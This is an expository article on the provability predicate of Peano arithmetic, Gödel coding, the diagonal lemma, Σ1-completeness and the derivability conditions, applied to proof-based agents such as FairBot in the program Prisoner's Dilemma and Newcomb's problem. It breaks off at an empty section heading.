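# The provability predicate of Peano arithmetic and its Σ1-completeness in reasoning about agents

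## Peano arithmetic and agents that act on proofs

Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard first-order theory of the natural numbers with addition and multiplication. It consists of a few axioms about numbers, a scheme for proofs by induction and the ordinary rules of logic. It can prove most of elementary number theory and describe its own proofs. Once every formula and proof has a code number, the claim that PA proves a certain sentence becomes a claim about numbers, and PA has a formula, called the provability predicate, that expresses it. Logicians have studied this formula since Kurt Gödel published his incompleteness theorems in 1931, mostly to learn what a formal theory can prove about itself.

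Since about 2010, a small literature in decision theory has also used the same formula to study agents that are computer programs. These agents can read source code, both their own and that of the programs they deal with, and they choose by looking for proofs about what those programs will do. Their actions depend on what PA proves, and often on what PA proves about its own proofs. Much of the reasoning relies on PA's Σ1-completeness, the property that whenever a computation ends with a certain result, PA proves that it does.

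### Language, axioms and proofs

The language of PA has a constant 0, a symbol S for the successor of a number (the next number up), and the symbols + and ×. To these it adds variables, equality and the logical signs: ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or", → for "if … then", ↔ for "if and only if", ∀ for "for every" and ∃ for "there is". Each natural number has a numeral, a standard name that consists of 0 with the right number of S's in front, so that SSS0 names three. Six axioms fix how the symbols behave:

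- ∀x ¬(Sx = 0)
- ∀x ∀y (Sx = Sy → x = y)
- ∀x (x + 0 = x)
- ∀x ∀y (x + Sy = S(x + y))
- ∀x (x × 0 = 0)
- ∀x ∀y (x × Sy = (x × y) + x)

These are enough for sums with particular numbers. To prove that one plus one is two, take S0 + S0. The fourth axiom turns it into S(S0 + 0), the third turns S0 + 0 into S0, and the result is SS0. General laws need more, and PA gets them from the induction scheme, which supplies one axiom for every formula φ(x) of the language:

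(φ(0) ∧ ∀x (φ(x) → φ(Sx))) → ∀x φ(x)

By induction, if 0 has a property, and Sx has it whenever x does, then every number has it. For example, induction proves the law ∀x (0 + x = x), because 0 + 0 = 0 by the third axiom, and if 0 + x = x, then 0 + Sx = S(0 + x) = Sx. The six axioms alone prove each instance of this law, but not the law itself.

A formal proof is a finite list of formulas, each of which is an axiom of PA, an axiom of pure logic, or a consequence of earlier formulas by a rule of inference. Knight's lecture notes *The Gödel Incompleteness Theorems* (2025) use only two rules: modus ponens, which derives ψ from φ and φ → ψ, and generalisation, which derives ∀x φ from φ. The last formula on the list is the one proved.

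A machine can check such a list line by line. PA has infinitely many axioms, because induction supplies one for each formula, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* points out that recognising an instance of the scheme is a routine mechanical task. To search for a proof, a program can test all finite strings of symbols in order of length, and it will eventually find a proof of any theorem. If the sentence has no proof, the program runs forever, and the search alone never shows that no proof exists.

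### Truth, consistency and soundness

The standard model of PA is the ordinary natural numbers with ordinary addition and multiplication, and unqualified "true" means true in that model. A sentence is provable in PA if there is a list of formulas that forms a proof of it from the axioms. PA also has nonstandard models, which satisfy every axiom but contain extra elements larger than all the ordinary numbers. Some sentences hold for the ordinary numbers but fail in a nonstandard model. Since PA proves exactly the sentences that hold in all of its models, these sentences are true but have no proof in PA.

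Gödel's first incompleteness theorem shows that if PA is consistent, there are true arithmetical sentences it cannot prove. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against concluding that these truths cannot be proved at all. The theorem concerns one formal system at a time, and a stronger system may prove what PA does not.

PA is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so PA is consistent exactly when it does not prove ⊥, a fixed contradiction such as 0 = S0. A theory is sound if everything it proves is true, which is a stronger condition that implies consistency. PA is sound because its axioms are true of the natural numbers and its rules of inference preserve truth.

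Consistency does not imply soundness. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that PA, if consistent, does not prove its own consistency, so adding the axiom "PA is inconsistent" does not produce a contradiction. The enlarged theory is consistent but has a false axiom. An agent that relied on its theorems would not contradict itself, but it could be wrong about the world. An agent that acts on PA's proofs therefore needs PA to be sound, so that when PA proves that another program will cooperate, that program does cooperate.

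### Σ1 and Π1 sentences

How a sentence relates to proof depends a good deal on its logical form. A bounded quantifier ranges only up to some stated number, as in ∀x ≤ n or ∃x ≤ n, where x ≤ y abbreviates ∃z (x + z = y). The statement that n is composite needs only bounded quantifiers, since it means that there are x ≤ n and y ≤ n, both greater than 1, with x × y = n. A computer can determine whether any particular n is composite by trying finitely many cases.

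A Σ1 sentence has the form ∃x φ(x), where x is unbounded and φ contains only bounded quantifiers. It is true when some number passes a test that a finite computation can carry out. A Π1 sentence is the negation of a Σ1 sentence, and is true when every number passes such a test. Sentences that PA proves equivalent to one of these forms also count as Σ1 or Π1.

"This program halts" is a Σ1 sentence. Maia (2023), in *The Characterization of Computation via Predicates And Some Consequences*, writes out the formula for a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A number can code the machine's whole state, and another number s can code a sequence of such states. The formula is true when there is an s whose first state is the starting state, whose last state is a halted one, and in which each later state follows from the one before by one step of the program. Given s, anyone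 can check these conditions. "This program never halts" is the negation, a Π1 sentence, which is true when no number codes a finished run.

If a program halts, running it for long enough will show this, but no amount of running can show that a program never halts. For example, a program could go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and halt at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. Proving that it never halts would mean proving Goldbach's conjecture, which has been open since the eighteenth century. In other cases a short argument is enough, such as when the program is a single instruction to jump back to its own beginning.

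### A program's output as a fact of arithmetic

Maia's formula needs one more clause to describe outputs, namely that the last state of the run contains the number y. The formula then expresses that program n halts on input a with output y, which is also a Σ1 statement. If the program does halt with output b, PA proves that it does. Maia also requires s to be the smallest number that codes such a run, which rules out other "runs" coded by the extra elements of nonstandard models. PA then proves that the program outputs b and nothing else.

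Agents are modelled inside arithmetic so that programs can search for proofs about what the agents will do. The source code of a deterministic program with no random inputs determines its output, just as two numbers determine their product. If the output is a choice between actions, then "this agent takes action 1" can be written as a sentence of PA. Another program that has the source code can search for a proof of that sentence. The agent can do the same if it contains its own source code, and there is a standard technique for writing such programs.

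*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) defines an agent as a formula of PA with one free variable. When agent X meets agent Y, Y's code number replaces the variable in X. X cooperates if the resulting sentence is true in the standard model and defects if it is false, so it has a definite action even when PA neither proves nor refutes the sentence. The formulas of interest are about provability: these agents cooperate on the condition that PA proves something about their opponent.

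### The Prisoner's Dilemma between programs

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. In the one-shot version they play only once, so they have no reputation to protect and no later round in which to retaliate. The table gives the payoffs, with the first number for the player who chooses the row.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
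|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, describes a game in which a player who defects gains 1 unit and destroys 2 of the other player's. Each player does better by defecting, whether the other cooperates (3 units against 2) or defects (1 against 0). Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing their choice alone. Both players would prefer mutual cooperation.

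Anatol Rapoport argued in the 1960s that rational players should still cooperate, an idea Douglas Hofstadter later called "superrationality". Two players who reason equally well about the same situation will reach the same conclusion, so they will either both cooperate or both defect, and both cooperating is better. Barasz and colleagues call it controversial whether similar reasoning is enough to justify cooperation. They instead make the stronger assumption that each player can predict what the other will do, and access to source code makes this assumption precise.

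Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, analyzed a game in which each player submits a program that makes the player's choices. He started from John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. A player can therefore submit a program that compares the two submitted texts, cooperates if they are identical and defects otherwise.

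Suppose both players submit this program. The texts match, both programs cooperate, and each player gets 2. If one player switches to any other program, the texts differ and the remaining copy defects. The player who switched then gets at most 1, so neither player can gain by switching. Tennenholtz calls a set of programs with this property a program equilibrium, which is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which players choose programs. Two programs that always defect also form a program equilibrium, so being able to read source code makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Tennenholtz proves that program equilibria can produce any payoffs that the players' strategies, including randomised ones, can yield, provided each player gets at least the amount the others could hold that player to, which is 1 in the game above.

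Earlier papers by Howard and McAfee described an agent that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Barasz and colleagues call it CliqueBot, and Critch calls it IsMeBot. No opponent can exploit it, but its cooperation is fragile. Critch observes that an irrelevant change to the code, such as an added comment, would make it defect, and that C++ and Python versions would defect against each other. More than twenty years after Tennenholtz's paper, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer describe his equilibria as "very brittle" in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*.

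A better agent would respond to what its opponent does, regardless of how its opponent's program is written. It could run that program to find out, but if the opponent does the same, each simulation starts another and neither program ever finishes. Other forms of simulation can work, and Cooper and colleagues find that programs that run their opponents' code are relatively robust. Barasz and colleagues instead have the agent search for a proof, because a proof can establish what a program does without running it. Their basic example, FairBot, cooperates if and only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it.

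### Newcomb's problem

The other standard puzzle has a single player. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and *Newcomb’s Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick, 1969) introduced it to philosophers. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor with an excellent record has already filled the boxes, and it put the million into the opaque box if and only if it predicted that the player would take that box alone.

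One argument for taking both boxes is that the money is already in place, nothing the player does now can change it, and two boxes always contain $1,000 more than one. The argument for taking one box is that people who do so almost always leave with $1,000,000, while those who take both almost always leave with $1,000.

Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of "could" could look like*, restated Newcomb's problem for programs. A program called world() computes the payoff and calls another program, agent(), twice. The first call represents the predictor, and the opaque box gets 1,000,000 unless agent() returns 2, which stands for taking both boxes. The second call is the choice itself. Both calls run the same deterministic code, so the prediction is always correct. The agent can read both programs and searches, up to some maximum length, for proofs of sentences of the form "if agent() = A, then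 world() = U". It then takes the action A for which it has found the largest payoff U. It is easy to prove from the code of world() alone that output 1 leads to 1,000,000 and output 2 leads to 1,000, so the agent returns 1 and gets 1,000,000.

In a usual control problem, as Nesov (2010) notes in *Controlling Constant Programs*, the outcome depends explicitly on a variable that the controller sets. Slepnev's world() has no such variable. It takes no input, and both its value and the agent's output are constants. The agent can rely only on the logical connection between these two constants, whose values it has not yet worked out. The Prisoner's Dilemma with shared source code has much the same structure, since an opponent that has read a player's code is in the position of the predictor. Barasz and colleagues call the two problems analogous.

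Proof-based agents are idealised models that do not describe how any deployed system makes choices. Slepnev's agent is an ordinary program that could be written today, but in the comments on his post he calls the approach "completely impractical" because the number of possible proofs grows so quickly with their length. Barasz and colleagues concede that the algorithms behind their agents are "often very far from efficient". Other versions could not run on any computer, because they assume a search through infinitely many proofs or a device that correctly reports whether a proof exists. Critch brings the model closer to real machines by limiting the length of proofs, but his example of a large limit is 10^100 characters. He defends studying such simple cases by comparing them to the small non-zero-sum games with which Thomas Schelling began his work on nuclear deterrence.

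## How arithmetic can say that a proof exists

FairBot's rule depends on what PA proves about its opponent. Writing this rule as a formula of PA requires expressing "PA proves φ" in a language whose formulas are only about numbers. Gödel solved this problem by giving every formula and proof a code number, now called its Gödel number, and defining the relation between a proof and the formula it proves as a relation between their codes.

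### Coding formulas and proofs

Any numbering will do, provided a computer can convert texts to numbers and back. Gödel used the exponents of prime factors. The Oxford lecture notes *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* (Isaacson 2019) use a simpler scheme that goes back to the logician W. V. Quine. It writes all of arithmetic with thirteen symbols and assigns each a digit in base 13, where η, ε and δ are the digits for ten, eleven and twelve.

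| Symbol | 0 | ′ | ( | ) | f | , | v | ¬ | → | ∀ | = | ≤ | # |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | η | ε | δ |

The stroke ′ means "successor" and follows its number, so 0′ is the same numeral as S0. Commas are tally marks that distinguish variables (`v,` and `v,,` and so on) and distinguish addition (`f,`) from multiplication (`f,,`). The sign # separates the lines of a proof.

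A formula's code is the number we get by replacing each symbol with its digit and reading the result in base 13. The false sentence 0 = 0′ becomes the digits 1, η, 1, 0, so its code is 1 × 13³ + 10 × 13² + 1 × 13 + 0 = 3,900. The numeral for n is a 0 with n strokes after it, so its digits are a 1 followed by n zeros, and its code is 13ⁿ.

A proof is a list of formulas, and its code has the digit δ before, between and after them. One of Isaacson's axioms is ¬0 = v,′, which means zero is not the successor of any number. Its digits are 71η650 and its code is 2,650,661. The list containing only this axiom has the digits δ71η650δ and the code 787,440,809. It is a proof because its single line is an axiom. The list containing only 0 = 0′ has the code 4,506,228. It is not a proof, because 0 = 0′ is not an axiom and has no earlier lines to follow from.

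### Handling lists with addition and multiplication

Joining two strings of digits x and y gives the number x × 13ᵏ + y, where k is the number of digits in y. For example, "0 =" has the code 23 and "0′" has the code 13, and 23 × 13² + 13 is 3,900 again. PA has no symbol for powers, but it can define the powers of 13 because 13 is prime. John Myhill observed that a number is a power of a prime p exactly when p divides all of its divisors except 1, and this condition can be written with only multiplication and bounded quantifiers. Isaacson uses it to define joining, and then to define relations such as "the digits of x occur in y" and "formula x comes before formula z in the list y".

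The digit δ can separate formulas because no formula contains it. Lists of arbitrary numbers, such as the successive machine states in Maia's halting formula, have no spare digit, since any digit might occur in the numbers. Gödel dealt with this using the Chinese remainder theorem, a result about numbers that leave prescribed remainders. Isaacson again follows Quine and separates the entries with a "frame", which is a 2, a string of 1s longer than any in the listed numbers, and another 2. The frame then contains the longest string of 1s between two 2s in the whole code, so a formula can use it to pick out the entries.

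Lists make powers definable. The equation xʸ = z holds when there is a list of pairs that starts with (0, 1) and ends with (y, z), where each step adds 1 to the first number and multiplies the second by x. Other step-by-step computations are definable in the same way, using a list of their stages.

### The formulas Prf and Prov

Isaacson builds the definition of a proof in stages, each of which is a condition on digits:

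- A number codes a variable if its digits are a 6 and then one or more 5s.
- It codes a formula if it occurs in a list where every entry is an equation or inequality, or comes from earlier entries by adding ¬, → or ∀.
- It codes an axiom if it is one of the basic axioms about numbers or fits one of the patterns for the rest. The logical axiom φ → (ψ → φ), for instance, has the digits 2φ82ψ8φ33, where φ and ψ stand for the digits of any two formulas.
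- It codes a proof if it is a list where every entry is an axiom or follows from earlier entries by modus ponens or generalisation. An entry b follows by modus ponens if some a and the formula 2a8b3, which is (a → b), both come earlier.

The induction scheme is the most awkward pattern because it contains φ(0) and φ(Sx), and substituting one term for another is laborious to describe in terms of digits. Isaacson uses Alfred Tarski's device of writing ∀v (v = 0 → φ(v)) in place of φ(0). The two are logically equivalent, and the longer formula's code can be formed by joining the codes of its parts.

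Prf(x, y) is the formula "y codes a proof, and x is one of its entries". The entry need not be the last one, since the part of the list up to any entry is itself a proof. The provability predicate is Prov(x) := ∃y Prf(x, y), and □φ is short for Prov(⌜φ⌝), where ⌜φ⌝ is the numeral for the code of φ. The textbook chapter *The Unprovability of Consistency* in *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* notes that the box is a little misleading, because □φ contains only this numeral and not φ itself. In Isaacson's coding, the consistency statement Con(PA) amounts to the claim that no number y satisfies Prf(3900, y).

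Given x and y, a program can check Prf(x, y) by splitting y at each δ and testing the lines one by one. Nearly all the quantifiers in the formula are bounded by y, because a number formed from part of y's digits is never larger than y. The exceptions are the quantifiers over lists that show that something is a term or a formula, since these lists may have larger codes than y. Isaacson remarks that one could find explicit bounds for these too, with considerable effort, but it is shorter to combine the unbounded quantifiers into one at the front. PA proves that ∃a ∃b φ is equivalent to ∃c (∃a ≤ c)(∃b ≤ c) φ. Prov(x) is therefore equivalent to a Σ1 formula, and every □φ is a Σ1 sentence.

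### What a search for a proof can establish

PA proves or refutes every particular case of Prf. As *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* explains, if n codes a proof of φ, then PA proves Prf(⌜φ⌝, n), and if it does not, then PA proves ¬Prf(⌜φ⌝, n). For the two lists above, PA proves Prf(2650661, 787440809) and ¬Prf(3900, 4506228).

Suppose an agent tests 0, 1, 2 and so on in search of a proof of φ. If it finds one at n, then PA proves Prf(⌜φ⌝, n) and therefore □φ. Another agent that reasons in PA can confirm this by checking only n.

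If φ has no proof, PA proves ¬Prf(⌜φ⌝, n) for each number n. But ¬□φ covers every n at once, and no finite number of these checks proves it. PA can prove that some programs never halt by a short general argument, but no such argument is available for ¬□φ if PA is consistent. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so a proof in PA that φ is unprovable would also give a proof in PA that PA is consistent, which the second incompleteness theorem rules out. A consistent PA therefore does not prove ¬□φ for any sentence φ, not even for 0 = 0′.

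### Formulas and agents that refer to their own code

FairBot's rule concerns how the opponent acts towards FairBot, so the formula has to refer to its own code. It can do this by containing a description from which its code can be computed. It cannot contain the numeral for its code, because the numeral for n has the code 13ⁿ, and any formula that contains this numeral has a code at least as large, which is more than n.

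The diagonal lemma guarantees that such descriptions exist. For every formula F(x) with one free variable, there is a sentence C such that PA proves C ↔ F(⌜C⌝). The proof constructs C as follows:

1. Let d(n) be the code of the sentence that results from putting the numeral for n in place of the free variable in the formula with code n. A program can compute d, so there is a formula D(x, y) that expresses d(x) = y. For each n, PA proves that d(n) is the only number y for which D(n, y) holds.
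2. Let H(x) be the formula ∃y (D(x, y) ∧ F(y)), which expresses that d(x) has the property F. Let h be the code of H(x).
3. Let C be the sentence H(h). It results from putting the numeral for h into the formula with code h, so its own code is d(h).
4. By step 1, PA proves that H(h) is equivalent to F(d(h)). Since d(h) is the code of C, this is the equivalence C ↔ F(⌜C⌝).

Isaacson credits Rudolf Carnap with the first general statement of the lemma, in a version where the equivalence is true but need not be provable. Arguments about agents require the provable version, because the agents act on what PA proves.

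When F(x) is ¬Prov(x), the lemma gives Gödel's sentence G, for which PA proves G ↔ ¬□G. If PA proved G, it would also prove □G, because the proof can be checked in PA, and so it would prove ¬G. So if PA is consistent, G has no proof in PA, and G is true because this is what it expresses.

The lemma also explains why these agents look for proofs rather than directly for truths. If PA had a formula True(x) that held of exactly the true sentences, the lemma would give a sentence that is true exactly when it is not true, which is impossible. An agent in the sense of Barasz and colleagues is a formula of PA, so its rule can refer to what PA proves about the opponent but has no general way to refer to what is true.

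A similar argument shows that no search can detect unprovability. Suppose that a Σ1 formula N(x) held of exactly the unprovable sentences, and take a sentence C that PA proves equivalent to N(⌜C⌝). If PA proves C, then N(⌜C⌝) is also provable, hence true, so C is unprovable. If PA does not prove C, then N(⌜C⌝) is a true Σ1 sentence, so PA proves it, and with it C. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so there is no such formula. Since "this program halts" is a Σ1 statement, no program halts on exactly the unprovable sentences. Therefore, no computer can always report correctly whether a proof exists.

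For FairBot, one needs a slightly more general lemma that allows an extra free variable. It yields a formula FB(x) such that, for every agent Y, PA proves

FB(⌜Y⌝) ↔ □Y(⌜FB⌝).

The left side means that FairBot cooperates with Y, and the right side means that PA proves that Y cooperates with FairBot. Ordinary programs can use the same construction. A program can store a text with a gap and fill the gap with a quotation of that text. If the text is chosen well, the result is the program's complete source code. An agent like Slepnev's can obtain its own code this way.

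### Proofs with nonstandard codes

If PA is consistent, then PA + ¬Con(PA) is also consistent and so has models. Each of these models contains an element y that satisfies Prf(3900, y), which means that y is a "proof" of 0 = 0′ in that model.

This element must be one of the model's extra elements, because PA proves ¬Prf(3900, n) for each of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Within the model it satisfies the definition of a proof, but nobody could write it out as a finite list of finite formulas and check it. Logicians call PA + ¬Con(PA) ω-inconsistent because it proves that some number has a certain property while refuting that property for every particular number.

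These models affect what PA can prove about agents. PA proves that everything follows from a contradiction, so in a model with a "proof" of 0 = 0′, every sentence has a "proof", including the sentence that a program that always defects will cooperate with FairBot. In such a model, FairBot cooperates with the defector. In reality no such proof exists and FairBot defects, but PA cannot prove that it defects, because PA's theorems must also hold in the nonstandard model.

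### Different formulas for the same theorems

Formulas other than Prov also pick out the theorems of PA. Kurahashi (2020), in *A note on derivability conditions*, calls any formula Pr(x) a provability predicate if PA proves Pr(⌜φ⌝) exactly when φ is a theorem of PA. PA can prove different general laws about different provability predicates.

A predicate that J. Barkley Rosser introduced in 1936 is the best-known example. It requires a proof of φ that comes before any proof of ¬φ:

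∃y (Prf(⌜φ⌝, y) ∧ (∀z ≤ y) ¬Prf(⌜¬φ⌝, z)).

If PA is consistent, a theorem's negation has no proof, so the extra clause excludes nothing and the predicate picks out the same theorems as Prov. Rosser used the idea to strengthen the first incompleteness theorem. Gödel had to assume more than consistency to show that PA does not refute G, but Rosser found a sentence that PA can neither prove nor refute as long as PA is consistent.

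Unlike Con(PA), the corresponding consistency statement for Rosser's predicate is easy to prove in PA. There is an ordinary proof of ¬(0 = 0′), with some code m. A proof of 0 = 0′ that satisfied Rosser's clause would need a code smaller than m, and PA can check that none of the finitely many smaller numbers codes a proof of 0 = 0′. The nonstandard "proof" of 0 = 0′ has a code larger than m, so the clause excludes it. PA has therefore proved only that 0 = 0′ would not count as provable in Rosser's sense, even if it could be derived from the axioms.

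The Rosser predicates that allow this easy proof of consistency lack some useful properties of the natural predicate. The natural predicate satisfies two laws that arguments about agents use constantly. If an implication and its antecedent are provable, so is the consequent, and if a sentence is provable, then it is provable that it is provable. According to *Arithmetical completeness theorems for monotonic modal logics* (2022), some Rosser predicates satisfy the first law and others satisfy the second. *Rosser provability and the second incompleteness theorem* (2019), also by Kurahashi, reports that none satisfies both. Also, for every Rosser predicate □ᴿ, there is a Σ1 sentence σ for which PA does not prove σ → □ᴿσ. If an agent relied on a Rosser predicate, PA could be unable to draw the usual conclusions from the fact that the agent had found a proof.

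Bailitis (2024), in *Löb's Theorem and Provability Predicates in Coq*, calls a predicate "external" if it merely picks out the right theorems, and "internal" if PA can also prove that the predicate obeys PA's own rules of deduction. This broadly follows Solomon Feferman's distinction between extensional and intensional ways of expressing provability. Prov is internal because its definition copies the rules of proof step by step. Satisfying the standard conditions on a provability predicate is not enough to express provability. Isaacson points out that the formula x = x satisfies them all, although it holds of every number, whether or not that number codes a theorem.

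The choice of provability predicate can change what an agent does. In 1952 Leon Henkin asked whether a sentence is provable if PA proves it equivalent to its own provability. Bailitis recounts that Georg Kreisel replied in 1953 with two external predicates, one for which such sentences are provable and a second for which PA neither proves nor refutes them. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that they are provable for Gödel's predicate. Henkin's question arises whenever FairBot meets an exact copy of itself. With FB in place of Y, the equivalence above becomes FB(⌜FB⌝) ↔ □FB(⌜FB⌝), so "FairBot cooperates with its copy" is equivalent to its own provability. With Gödel's predicate, PA proves this sentence and the two copies cooperate, whereas with Kreisel's second predicate PA does not prove it and they defect.

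## Σ1-completeness, and why Peano arithmetic can prove it of itself

Löb's answer to Henkin's question relies on three laws that Gödel's provability predicate obeys. One holds because joining two proofs gives a longer proof. The other two come from Σ1-completeness. PA proves every true Σ1 sentence, and for each Σ1 sentence σ it also proves σ → □σ. True Σ1 sentences can be proved by calculation, but proving σ → □σ takes more work because PA often cannot determine whether σ is true.

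### Proving the true Σ1 sentences

Isaacson and Maia both give the standard proof, which starts with terms and works up to sentences with quantifiers. If a letter such as n stands for a particular number, then in a formula it stands for that number's numeral.

A closed term, such as (2 + 3) × 4, contains no variables and so has a definite value. PA proves that the term equals the numeral for that value. For the sum of two numerals, repeated use of the axiom x + Sy = S(x + y) reduces the second numeral to 0, and the axiom x + 0 = x then completes the calculation. For a product, the axiom x × Sy = (x × y) + x reduces multiplication to repeated addition. Longer terms need the same calculations, starting from the innermost brackets.

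PA can then prove or refute any equation between closed terms. If the equation is true, both sides equal the same numeral, and PA proves it. If it is false, the sides equal different numerals, and PA refutes it by removing successors. For example, if 2 = 5, then removing two S's from each side gives 0 = 3, but 0 is not a successor. PA can therefore also prove or refute every combination of these equations with ¬, ∧, ∨ and →.

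Bounded quantifiers reduce to finite lists of cases. PA proves that x ≤ 0 is equivalent to x = 0, and that x ≤ Sn is equivalent to "x ≤ n or x = Sn". By definition, x ≤ Sn means that x + z = Sn for some z. If z is 0, then x = Sn. Otherwise z is Sw for some w, so S(x + w) = Sn, which gives x + w = n and hence x ≤ n. The converse is equally easy to prove. Repeating this step shows that x ≤ 2 is equivalent to x = 0 ∨ x = 1 ∨ x = 2, and similarly for every other numeral. The sentence (∀x ≤ 2)ψ(x) is therefore equivalent to ψ(0) ∧ ψ(1) ∧ ψ(2), and (∃x ≤ 2)ψ(x) to ψ(0) ∨ ψ(1) ∨ ψ(2). Removing all the bounded quantifiers leaves a sentence that PA can settle by calculation.

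Now let ∃x φ(x) be a true Σ1 sentence, where φ contains only bounded quantifiers. Then φ(n) is true for some number n. PA proves φ(n), and ∃x φ(x) follows by logic.

Take the sentence ∃x (x × x = 9). The witness is 3, and the calculation is:

- 3 × 0 = 0
- 3 × 1 = (3 × 0) + 3 = 0 + 3 = 3
- 3 × 2 = (3 × 1) + 3 = 3 + 3 = 6
- 3 × 3 = (3 × 2) + 3 = 6 + 3 = 9

Each addition of 3 is itself a short calculation. The last one is

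6 + SSS0 = S(6 + SS0) = SS(6 + S0) = SSS(6 + 0) = SSS6,

and SSS6 is the numeral for 9. The whole derivation uses sixteen instances of the axioms: four for multiplication and twelve for addition. PA has now proved 3 × 3 = 9, and it concludes that ∃x (x × x = 9).

The sentence ∃x (x × x = 8) is false, but the theorem does not guarantee that PA refutes it. If the quantifier were bounded, as in (∃x ≤ 8)(x × x = 8), PA could refute the sentence with nine calculations. Without a bound, PA needs a general proof that the square of any number from 3 upwards is at least 9. PA can prove this, but there are other false Σ1 sentences that it cannot refute.

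The proof uses very little of PA, and Isaacson and Maia carry it out for theories without induction axioms. It does not assume that PA is consistent, and it applies to any theory that contains PA's axioms. PA + ¬Con(PA) is therefore also Σ1-complete, although it proves the false Σ1 sentence □⊥. Inferring that a program halts from a proof in PA that it does requires the converse property, Σ1-soundness, which PA has because all its theorems are true.

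It also follows that a Σ1 sentence is false if PA does not prove it. For example, suppose a program searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture and halts if it finds one. Showing that PA does not prove that this program halts would prove the conjecture.

### The derivability conditions

The three laws are known as the Hilbert–Bernays–Löb derivability conditions:

- **D1:** if PA proves φ, then PA proves □φ.
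- **D2:** PA proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
- **D3:** PA proves □φ → □□φ.

According to Kurahashi, David Hilbert and Paul Bernays established D1 and D2, and Löb introduced D3.

D1 follows from Σ1-completeness. If PA proves φ, then some number codes a proof of φ, so □φ is a true Σ1 sentence and PA proves it. The converse of D1, that PA proves φ whenever it proves □φ, requires Σ1-soundness. In *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, Saitou and Noguchi (2026) call this converse Kreisel's condition and treat it separately from the other three conditions.

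D2 holds because PA can prove that two proofs can be joined into one. If y codes a proof of φ → ψ and z codes a proof of φ, then putting one list of lines after the other and adding ψ at the end gives a proof of ψ. Every earlier line is still an axiom or a consequence of lines before it, and ψ follows by modus ponens. PA has to prove this for all y and z at once, which requires general laws about lists, such as the law that the lines of the second list keep their order when they are appended to the first. Bailitis wrote out this argument in full formal detail, using a long series of lemmas about lists, addition and inequality, some of which require induction.

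D1 and D2 together give a rule that arguments about agents use all the time: if PA proves φ → ψ, then PA proves □φ → □ψ. D1 supplies □(φ → ψ), and D2 turns it into □φ → □ψ.

D3 is a special case of provable Σ1-completeness, the theorem that PA proves σ → □σ for every Σ1 sentence σ. D3 does not follow from D1 alone, because D1 applies only when PA has proved φ, whereas D3 is an implication inside PA, where □φ is only an assumption.

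### Why σ → □σ needs a separate proof

For every Σ1 sentence σ, the implication σ → □σ is true. If σ is true, PA proves σ, so □σ is true. If σ is false, the implication holds trivially. But PA does not prove every true sentence, and σ → □σ is generally not Σ1, so ordinary Σ1-completeness does not guarantee that PA proves it.

PA can easily prove σ → □σ in two cases. If σ is true, PA proves □σ, and if PA refutes σ, the implication follows by logic. As Isaacson points out, these cases cover every σ with only bounded quantifiers. The remaining cases are the false Σ1 sentences that PA cannot refute. One of these is □⊥, which holds in some nonstandard models of PA. PA's theorems are true in all of its models, so if PA proves □⊥ → □□⊥, then □□⊥ must hold in those models too.

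PA therefore has to reason from the assumption σ alone. Since σ has the form ∃x φ(x), the earlier proof took an x for which φ(x) holds and showed by calculation that φ(x) has a proof. PA can't directly repeat this calculation, because inside PA x is a variable standing for an arbitrary number, and there is no particular numeral to calculate with.

### The numeral of x

The expression □(x + y = z), read literally, means that PA proves the formula x + y = z with its variables free. PA proves such a formula only if it proves it for all values of the variables, so □(x + y = z) is false. Under this reading, PA does not prove x = 0 → □(x = 0). If it did, setting x to 0 would give a proof in PA that PA proves x = 0 for every x.

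Isaacson credits Solomon Feferman with the notation that avoids this problem. A dot over a variable inside the code of a formula means "put the numeral of this number here". So ⌜ẋ + ẏ = ż⌝ is a function of x, y and z, and its value at 2, 3 and 5 is the code of the sentence 2 + 3 = 5. The formula □(ẋ + ẏ = ż) has x, y and z as free variables and means that PA proves the sentence we get by putting the numerals for their values into x + y = z.

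PA can define this function because the numeral of x has a simple code, which is 13ˣ in Isaacson's coding. To insert the numeral into a formula, Isaacson again uses Tarski's device and writes ∀v (v = ẋ → φ(v)) in place of φ(ẋ).

The general theorem can now include free variables. For every Σ1 formula φ(x), PA proves

φ(x) → □φ(ẋ),

and similarly for formulas with more variables. When φ has no free variables, there is nothing to dot, and this is the implication σ → □σ.

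The proof uses versions of D1 and D2 for formulas with free variables. The version of D1 says that if PA proves φ(x), then PA proves □φ(ẋ). This is easy for any particular n, since PA proves φ(n) and so by D1 it also proves □φ(n). Isaacson's notes give this argument and point out that the result with a variable in place of n does not follow from it. PA can prove every instance of a general statement without proving the statement itself, as with Con(PA).

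Kurahashi lists a law that fills the gap:

□∀x φ(x) → ∀x □φ(ẋ).

PA proves the law □∀x φ(x) → ∀x □φ(ẋ) as follows. Given a proof of ∀x φ(x) and any number x, adding the logical axiom ∀x φ(x) → φ(ẋ) and then φ(ẋ) gives a proof of φ(ẋ), provided that the numeral substituted for ẋ is always a term. PA proves this by induction, since the numeral of 0 is a term and the numeral of Sx is the numeral of x with one more S. If PA proves φ(x), it also proves ∀x φ(x), so it proves □∀x φ(x) by D1 and then ∀x □φ(ẋ) by the law.

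### Sums and products

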